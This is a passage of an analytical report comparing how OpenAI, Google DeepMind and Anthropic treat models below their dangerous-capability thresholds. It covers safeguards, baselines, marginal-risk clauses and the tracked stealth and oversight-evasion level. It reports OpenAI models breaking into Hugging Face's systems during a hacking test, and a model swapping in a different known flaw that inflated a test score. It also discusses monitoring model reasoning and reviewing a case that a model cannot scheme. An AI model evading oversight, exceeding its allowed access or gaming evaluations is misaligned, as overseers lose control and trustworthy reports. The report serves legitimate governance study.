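Version 2 also widened the range below High in one respect. The beta rated a model high if it could help an expert develop any new biological or chemical threat, because OpenAI regarded even a weak new threat as a sign that catastrophic ones might follow. In version 2, High covers helping novices with known threats, and Critical covers only highly dangerous new threats, so helping an expert develop a weak new threat meets neither definition. A model that can do this could probably help novices with known threats too, so the gap may matter little in practice.

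OpenAI no longer sets thresholds for some subjects. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and several kinds of autonomous behaviour, to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical levels. It handles persuasion outside the framework. Without a threshold for nuclear weapons, OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building them, and tests whether they do.

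OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model that might plausibly reach a capability threshold. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders. If the model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and "recommend no further action". The group can also ask for deeper research, such as testing by human experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

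When the framework requires no further action on a model, OpenAI's other rules still apply to it, including the usage policies and the Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI also continues to investigate misuse, including covert influence campaigns. Version 2 does not set a minimum standard for any of these measures. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, but it promises information about safeguards only for models that have reached High.

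OpenAI kept some of the early warning that the lower levels were supposed to give. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI says it will start work on the safeguards before formally determining whether the model has crossed it. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' score on capture-the-flag contests, in which the entrant breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden text, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

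### How clear the line is

The wording of the High threshold matters more now that it is the only one separating ordinary models from dangerous ones. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that "enables" them to create a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

The same critique calls the cybersecurity wording vague and objects to its emphasis on automation. A model reaches High by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and both of OpenAI's examples involve automating the work. AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The beta defined medium as speeding up attackers in this way, so version 2 leaves unclear how much a model can speed them up and still be below High. The critique does not treat this as an emergency,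 because a company can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers, and small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse.

OpenAI considers "the totality of available evidence", including how sound each test is, rather than applying the wording mechanically. There are good reasons for this. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The result would have counted as a success under a fixed pass mark, but OpenAI concluded that scores on this test might be inflated.

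Results can also conflict across tests. GPT-6 Sol passed the indicative threshold on two of four biology tests, scoring 50.6% against a threshold of 31% for troubleshooting virology experiments and 45.3% against 36.4% for troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. It fell short on the other two, in one case by less than a percentage point. OpenAI treated Sol as High. A rule requiring a pass on only one test would have given the same result, but a rule requiring a pass on all four would have put Sol below High.

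In this case OpenAI used its discretion cautiously, but nothing in version 2 would have stopped it from deciding the other way. The people weighing the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model. According to the critique, the company's leaders would get their way in any disagreement with the Safety Advisory Group or the board. Judgement is probably unavoidable with tests this imperfect, so outsiders need to see the reasoning as well as the decision.

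### The 2026 documents

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has three tiers each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat much of the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers the range below them, so OpenAI again has a public description of it.

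For CBRN weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor uplift. OpenAI's examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. This definition roughly combines the old low and medium levels, although medium had allowed "meaningfully improved" help for experts. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model may give material technical assistance to an attack already under way, as long as the methods are known. The examples include campaigns against several organisations at once and advice on prolonging a campaign.

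Tier 1 has no safeguards of its own. OpenAI says it adjusts its protections to a model's capability and how the model is released. But for every model the document covers, OpenAI must record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes might undermine that conclusion. This requirement is more demanding than the Preparedness Framework, under which a model below High may need no further action.

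The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both figures are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not lower the capability needed for Tier 2. A Tier 1 model that helps an expert, or speeds up a known kind of cyberattack, might well contribute to harm on this smaller scale.

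When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But that July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and promised to revise the framework.

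Before changing its framework, OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models. By November it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for the model's capabilities and level of access.

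These measures address a danger that the baseline safeguards were not designed for. Refusals and usage policies restrain customers, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing and involved no malicious customer. The measures apply to frontier models, so they do not necessarily raise the minimum safeguards for a small model that is below High in every category.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. That month, OpenAI still quoted version 2's definition of High when it classified GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

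### OpenAI's current models below High

The first models that OpenAI released under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in all three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The models it released in the summer and autumn of 2026 are below High only in AI self-improvement, if in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as below High in that category alone. The same is true of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and of the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, so even an everyday chat model now has safeguards for High capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

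A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. High capability in biology or cybersecurity requires both strong security and safeguards against misuse, but High capability in self-improvement requires only the security. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which are just below the self-improvement threshold, must already meet that security standard because of their ratings in the other two categories, so version 2 would list no additional safeguards if OpenAI decided that one of them had reached High in self-improvement.

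## Google DeepMind's levels below the critical threshold

In April 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a level below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI had removed the levels below its own High threshold a year earlier. The three earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework contained little about models below a CCL, and Google relied mainly on its general safety practices to cover them.

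### Versions 1.0 to 3.0

The first version, published in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024), came closest to naming a baseline. The company ranked protections from weakest to strongest, with four levels for deployment and five for security, and called the lowest level of each "Status quo". At this level, deployment protections were safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse and harmful behaviour, while security protections were ordinary industry controls such as multi-factor authentication, basic access restrictions and red-team tests. The next deployment level added safeguards aimed at a particular dangerous capability. The level after that required Google to show before release that the safeguards met a robustness target.

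Google left matching these levels to CCLs for a later version, so a reader could only infer that it meant "Status quo" for models below every CCL.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped both rankings. It recommended a security level for each CCL, taken from a scheme by the research organisation RAND, and set out a single procedure for deployment. Google would build safeguards, write a safety case and release the model only if a governance body approved the case. The company said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that all critical capabilities warranted this thorough process, but the process applied only to models that had reached a CCL. If a model set off a warning that it was nearing a CCL but turned out to be "quite distant" from it, Google might only test it more.

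In version 2.0, Google did ask for an argument about less capable models in one domain, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. It proposed that developers write a safety case arguing either that the model had not reached the CCL and so could not substantially undermine control, or that an automated monitor would catch it if it tried. Google dropped this proposal from version 3.0.

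Google DeepMind first stated a general rule for models below the CCLs in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It would deem a model that reached none of the CCLs to pose an acceptable level of severe risk. A footnote added that Google would still apply mitigations before releasing such a model, since it used them throughout development against a wide range of risks.

Google also rewrote the CCLs, which changed what a model could do while staying below them. Under version 2.0, a model reached the CCL for CBRN weapons if its help with scientific protocols substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 instead required the help to result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Version 2.0 also had a CCL for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking organisations with limited security, but Google removed it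 and kept only the one for high-impact attacks. A model that could automate break-ins at poorly defended small businesses might therefore have reached a CCL in February 2025 and been below all of them in September.

Google's threshold for accelerating AI research no longer includes a number. Google gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as an example in version 1.0 and a twofold speed-up in AI progress in version 2.0. Since version 3.0, the threshold has required only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous governance. That is a reasonable way to direct effort, but it leaves more to the general practices that apply below the CCLs.

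### Alert thresholds

Google's tests for dangerous capabilities, which it calls early warning evaluations, have always included a margin. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat short of a CCL, and a model whose test results reach that threshold may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. If Google tested every six months, for example, the threshold would have to allow for at least six months of progress.

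In version 1.0 of its framework, Google aimed to test its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. Since version 3.0, Google has assessed each new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions of that model only if their capabilities have materially increased.

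When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger mitigations. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable because an alert that every new model triggers is no longer informative. Because the threshold can change, an outsider who learns that a model has not reached it also needs to know whether Google has moved it.

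A model that crosses an alert threshold has still not reached the CCL, and Google can release it without a safety case. The alert warns that a model may reach the CCL soon, and the model that triggers it may pose no more than an ordinary risk. Alert thresholds therefore don't create a separate tier of models, which would need its own level of harm and its own requirements. Google introduced such a tier in version 3.1.

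### Tracked Capability Levels

Google published version 3.1 of its safety framework on 17 April 2026. The framework's two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) mark the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Flynn and colleagues described them as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner.

A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm.

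The other level covers stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use details about where and how it is running. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without additional mitigations, Google cannot rule out it "significantly undermining human control".

When a model reaches the CBRN level, Google develops safeguards for that capability. These may include further safety training, monitoring, account enforcement, user identity checks and a bug bounty. Google then tests the safeguards and writes an assessment of the remaining risk. In it, Google can take into account how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and whether other companies already offer a similar model with weaker protections. An internal governance body must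 find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model externally.

The deployment process at a CCL is almost the same as at a TCL, but Google must supplement the assessment with a safety case. Google also recommends a specific security level for the model's weights at a CCL, but not at a TCL.

| Highest level reached in a domain | Harm at issue | Required before general release | Security of the weights |
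|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a TCL nor a CCL | Google expects no substantial contribution to significant or severe harm | Nothing further under the framework | No recommended level |
| TCL | Significant but not severe | Residual risk assessment; proportionate mitigations where needed; internal approval | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| CCL | Severe | Residual risk assessment with a safety case; mitigations; internal approval | A recommended level, or whatever Google judges adequate |

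The recommended security level for misuse CCLs is 2+, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The requirements for the stealth level differ in that Google reassesses the risk periodically and considers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, as well as public releases. It may also accept the risk because the model seems very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Google can therefore release a model that can evade basic oversight if it has good evidence that the model would not try. This is weaker reassurance than showing that the model can't evade oversight, since its propensities may change between testing and use.

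Only the CBRN level was entirely new. The stealth level had appeared in almost the same words in versions 2.0 and 3.0, as a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. In version 3.0, Google described that CCL as illustrative and set no rule for accepting the risk. Google lowered its rank by making it a TCL, but also gave it a definite process for the first time.

Google also removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that could undermine human control even while a monitor read their reasoning. Version 3.1 has no CCL for stealth, and the CCLs in the same domain cover the ability to accelerate or automate AI research. A model that learned to evade such monitoring would presumably do badly in a residual risk assessment, but Google would not have to write a safety case for it unless it also reached one of the research levels.

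### Reactions to the new levels

A GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), considered the TCLs a clear improvement. Earlier versions required mitigations mainly for severe harm, whereas the TCLs require Google to manage some risks before they become severe. The researcher called this good practice and suggested that other leading developers consider it.

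The same researcher criticised both definitions. The CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain the difference in practical terms. Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's framework gave figures for the disasters they covered, but version 3.1 gives none for either word. A reader cannot tell whether a chemical attack that killed fifty people would count as significant or severe, although the answer could determine whether Google must write a safety case. Google estimates the harm from particular attack scenarios when it assesses a model, but regards those estimates as highly uncertain. Publishing even rough ranges would show how it distinguishes the two levels.

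The researcher found the stealth definition "notably vague" and said it was unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level. Google has relevant tests, which it used on Gemini 3 Pro before it created the TCL, but it has not stated in the framework how many of them a model would have to pass. The researcher thought this was arguably the most important TCL to define well.

Even a detailed argument that a model lacks these abilities can have gaps. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's case that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. They found new concerns that materially affected the scope of the case. Outsiders could find these problems because Google had published the argument. Version 3.1 does not require a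 safety case for a model below the stealth level, or for one that has reached it.

The researcher's other complaints were about accountability. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but not when it would do so or what they would see. The new governance section does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. These omissions matter more for a TCL than for a numerical limit, because whether a model has reached a TCL is largely a matter of judgement.

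### The rule for models that reach neither level

Under the risk acceptance criteria in section 1.3.5 of version 3.1, Google deems a model that reaches no TCL or CCL acceptable for further development and deployment because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This is a short form of the inability argument, and the clearest statement in the three companies' frameworks of why a baseline is enough. OpenAI's equivalent is a recommendation of no further action, with no reason given.

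Under this rule, the decision depends entirely on the capability assessment, which Google acknowledges will often involve some subjective analysis. As with Anthropic's ASL-2 Standard, Google does not have to show how well its refusals and monitoring work. The word "should" also expresses an expectation rather than a finding, so if the tests miss a capability, a model that ought to have had stronger safeguards still passes.

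The reasoning has a gap in two of the four domains, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, because they have no TCL. In version 3.0, Google accepted models below the CCLs only with respect to severe risk, but version 3.1 extends that conclusion to significant risk. A model below the cyber CCL could still help with attacks that cause significant damage, yet it would count as acceptable under the rule because it is assumed to lack that ability. Google says it may add TCLs in further domains as its understanding of the threats develops, which would close the gap.

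Google says it applies safety and security measures throughout development, and sometimes before a model reaches a TCL or CCL. Its other responsibility practices address risks outside the framework's scope, and it considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff at the current misuse levels. But since dropping the "Status quo" levels, Google has not listed a minimum set of safeguards in the framework for models that reach neither a TCL nor a CCL.

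### How Google reports that a model is below a level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the rule under version 3.0. It tested the model in each domain, concluded that it had reached no CCL and, citing its acceptance criteria and general safety practices, deemed it acceptable for deployment. The results were far from uniform:

| Domain | Main finding for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold | CCL |
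|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally too little novelty or detail to help much | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattack | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first test set and none of 13 from start to finish in the second | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than a comparison without generative AI, but no significant gain over earlier models | Not reached | Not reached |
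| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models, but well short of the alert threshold | Not reached | Not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness (exploratory) | Solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 awareness challenges | None reported | Not reached |

In cybersecurity, a model that had nearly exhausted one set of tests received the same CCL verdict as one that could do very little, but the alert threshold distinguished between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to cross that threshold, and Google said it would continue to deploy mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that model had also crossed the cyber alert threshold but had not reached the CCL.

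The CBRN result is harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the CBRN alert threshold. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross even the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA cloning test and showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test.

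Between the two assessments, Google had moved to version 3.0 of its safety framework, which it called better calibrated to real-world harm. Google may be right, since a high score on a quiz does not show that a novice could build a weapon. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. The change from "reached" to "not reached" reflected a new standard and does not show that the newer model was less capable. Google kept its CBRN mitigations anyway, so Gemini 3 Pro had more protection than the framework required.

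If Google's evidence cannot show that a model is below a CCL, Google gives it an intermediate label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and applies mitigations accordingly. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, is not clearly below the levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the CCL and the TCL for CBRN weapons. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it cannot rule out that, without mitigations, the model is "approaching" the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information and the stealth TCL. Google also reports a significant step up in capability from earlier Gemini models and says it added mitigations in response.

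The word "approaching" fits the rule poorly, because the rule depends on whether a model has reached a level. It is especially hard to interpret for stealth, where the TCL is already defined by what Google cannot rule out. The company is saying it cannot rule out that a model is close to the point at which it could not rule out a loss of control. The practical position is clearer for biology, where a model close to the CCL has probably passed the TCL, since the two levels differ only in the scale of harm.

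Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the 217-page report but found its presentation of the thresholds sloppy and confusing, and he often could not tell what a score meant. He noted that Google and its competitors increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thought their practical decisions had seemed reasonable so far, but that this method would fail at a company without a strong safety culture.

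Google has kept the same levels through these releases. Google DeepMind's safety page lists version 3.1 of the framework as the latest, and the Argon report still used TCLs in October. Later that month, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and cybersecurity with safeguards built on Argon's. Google planned to offer Carbon first to a limited group of cyber defenders and then to other trusted partners, and to refine the safeguards before wider release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026).

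## Why developers accept lighter safeguards below the threshold

All three companies have argued that a model that could not contribute much to a disaster does not need strong safeguards against doing so. Google DeepMind's rule for models that reach none of its capability levels is a short version of this argument. Developers also point to the cost of strong safeguards and the difficulty of designing them for models that do not exist yet. The first argument is the most important, and it depends on how well a developer can measure a model's capability and what the developer compares the model with.

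### The inability argument

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas its framework tracked. Refusals and monitoring played no part in that judgement. The argument is easier to examine as a formula:

extra expected harm = *N* × *s* × *u* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people who try to use the model for a severe attack, *s* is each person's chance of getting past the safeguards, *u* is how much the model's full help would raise that person's chance of success, and *H* is the harm a successful attack would do. The inability argument is about *u*. If *u* is close enough to zero, the product is small even when the safeguards stop nobody (*s* = 1).

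Take an invented example in which 200 people try to use a model to make a weapon, and each success would kill 10,000 people.

| Added chance of success (*u*) | Chance of getting past the safeguards (*s*) | Extra expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 |

The weak model in the first row causes two expected deaths with no working safeguards. The model in the other rows is a thousand times more helpful, so its developer must stop 999 of every 1,000 people who try in order to bring expected deaths back down to two. This is hard to do because *s* covers all of a person's attempts. If each person makes 100 independent attempts, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of working.

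Suppose the developer believes it has the weak model, but there is a 5% chance that *u* is really 0.001. The expected number of deaths without safeguards is then 0.05 × 2,000 + 0.95 × 2, or about 102, almost all from the unlikely case. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of this mistake would double the original figure from two to four. Weak safeguards are therefore enough below the threshold only if the developer can trust its measurement of the model.

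A developer's finding of low risk may be wrong or poorly supported. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities after release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an external review, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

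Developers mainly respond by requiring evidence that a model lacks the capability before they apply lighter safeguards, as Anthropic did in version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic expected that this might keep models under stronger safeguards for a substantial period without clear evidence that they were close to the threshold. In the example, a developer with a 5% doubt acts as though *u* were 0.001. This is sensible because the expected harm is so lopsided, but it works only for doubts the developer knows it has.

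Intermediate safeguards can also serve as insurance. With the same 5% doubt, safeguards that stop nine people in ten would reduce the expected deaths from about 102 to about 10. This is a good reason to want a fairly robust baseline even for a model that is probably harmless, but a rule based only on whether a model has reached a threshold doesn't account for it.

The formula's simplifications mostly understate the danger of capable models. A more useful model will probably attract more attempts, so *N* rises with *u*. People skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be better than average at using the answers. The formula also covers only misuse, not harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

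Developers still use the inability argument above the thresholds, but for stronger adversaries. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from its ASL-3 Security Standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, and accepts that an early version of this argument may rely heavily on the models' limitations.

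For misuse of the leading models, however, developers now mostly point to their safeguards rather than to the models' limited capabilities. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Eighteen months earlier, Anthropic had still released most of its models on the basis that they could not help much with such attacks.

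### Proportionality and the cost of safeguards

Anthropic's policy has always called for safeguards in proportion to a model's risk. Its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the aim as safety standards "commensurate with" a model's potential for catastrophe. Version 2.2 of the policy added that this approach let the company concentrate its strictest safeguards on the riskiest models and allow more flexibility for the rest. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise said it addressed risks in proportion to their severity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that disrupt the company's products as little as possible.

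This reasoning assumes that strong safeguards are expensive to run and block some harmless requests. The most detailed public figures are for classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. At that rate, a service would refuse an extra 3,800 conversations per million, most of them presumably harmless.

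The burden of these safeguards then fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, when run in the background. The system first checks each exchange with a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only exchanges the probe marks as suspicious go to a second classifier that needs more compute.

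The new system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the earlier guards. These figures imply that the new system needed roughly 1/27 as much computing power as the earlier guards. If that ratio also applies to the 23.7% overhead, the new overhead is about 1%.

At that price, it is hard to argue that computing costs alone justify leaving a model without classifiers. OpenAI also notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most releases may need few new ones. Once a company has built safeguards for its largest model, extending them to a small one costs much less. Anthropic's decision to put weapons filters on Haiku 5.5 fits this pattern. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic said it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost to the company.

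Other burdens have not obviously eased. An average refusal rate does not show who is refused, and a biologist may run into a weapons filter every day while most customers never see it. Anthropic limited this problem for Claude Opus 4 by aiming the new deployment measures narrowly at certain weapons-related tasks, as it later explained. A filter for another domain needs its own definition of harmful content and will produce its own errors. Protecting model weights also requires staff, which Anthropic estimates at 5 to 10% of all employees for ASL-3.

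For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends a security level not designed to stop the most capable states, although it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such models. It reasons that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so the harm higher security would do to innovation is probably not justified.

Google may be right about this, but it gains from faster innovation, while other people would suffer most of the harm if it were wrong. None of the three frameworks contains a figure for how much safety a given amount of innovation is worth. Proportionality is a sound principle for choosing between safeguards, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has applied it fairly. The argument for proportionality is strongest for a small developer with no existing safeguards to reuse, and Anthropic says regulators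 should try to spare such developers unnecessary work.

### Waiting until the safeguards can be specified

Developers also say they cannot choose safeguards for future models far in advance. In 2023, Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and left higher safety levels to be defined later. Google says it may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific mitigations, so that the mitigations reflect the threats at that time.

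On this view, releasing models with light safeguards lets the developer learn how people misuse its products before a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic argued in 2023 that its safety framework also let it use the most powerful models from one level to develop safety features for the next. It also argued that it would need to solve safety problems to continue scaling, because it would have to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

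The plan depends on the safeguards being ready in time. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but the change removed a deadline that was about to matter, since Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 less than two months later.

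OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026. Its 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical cyber capability, and required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified them. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, still in development, might have reached that level. OpenAI responded by running automated monitors on all of Astra's work as an agent. The monitors read the model's reasoning and could prompt a security team to interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI also planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that ran its riskier tests.

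The threshold did prompt OpenAI to act, and the company says it had already used its framework to manage a similar transition in biology in 2025. But OpenAI announced the evidence about Astra only after other models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, a real intrusion that showed which safeguards were missing.

Some later safeguards may not be available. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Being unable to specify a safeguard is a good reason not to write a detailed list in advance, but a much weaker reason to assume that the safeguard will exist when it is needed.

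### Choosing a comparison

The value of *u* depends on what an attacker could have done without the model, and the companies use different baselines for this. In version 2.2, Anthropic compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, assuming an attacker who had money and up to a year but no specialist expertise.

Measuring a model's uplift against a later baseline makes the model look safer. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a difficult laboratory step with 2021 tools, 5% with 2023 tools, 15% with last year's AI models and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over the 2021 tools, 15 over the 2023 tools and 5 over last year's models.

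If the threshold were an uplift of 10 points and each year's model added 5 points to the last, a baseline that moved every year would put every model below the threshold. But after four years, novices would be 20 points more likely to succeed. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic said it chose 2023 as its baseline to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. Anthropic admitted that comparing with 2023 was difficult in practice, and a researcher testing that comparison today must keep the control group away from tools that most people now use. An old baseline can also become irrelevant to whether a new model should be restricted. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, restricting the new one inconveniences its legitimate users and may barely hinder an attacker.

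Anthropic rejected that last argument in its 2023 policy and left rivals' models out of the comparison, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". Later frameworks are more permissive.

| Framework | Uplift measured against | Effect of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Search engines and textbooks | Excluded |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Tools of 2021 | May adjust required safeguards, under three conditions |
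| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Online resources of 2023 | May lower required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | A world without generative AI | May count when Google judges the remaining risk or chooses a security level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | For new chemical and biological weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | May help justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |

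All the later frameworks measure uplift against a baseline that stays fixed or excludes generative AI, so a rival's release does not by itself move a model below a threshold. The release can still change the safeguards required for a model above the threshold. Such a model could therefore remain classified as dangerous but have protections closer to the baseline safeguards.

### Marginal-risk clauses

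Marginal-risk clauses allow this. OpenAI may use its clause only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

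Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold. If it lowered its safeguards, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate it. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Google's version does not require equivalent public disclosure or special approval.

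Conditions like these restrain a single company, but they do not solve the problem that arises when several companies use the same argument. If two developers offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would achieve little while the other remained available, even though withdrawing both might achieve a great deal. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the weaker developer's, but they could still be poor.

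Mowshowitz summarised version 3 as an end to Anthropic's commitment to withhold potentially unsafe models if another company had released one first. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as version 3, Holden Karnofsky defended the change and said Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. Version 2.2 does include this warning, but version 1.0 specifically ruled out treating rivals' models as an excuse for Anthropic's own. Williams and Freund thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

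Anthropic now promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Without that statement, a series of accurate reports of low marginal risk could hide a high and rising total risk.

### Whether small contributions add up

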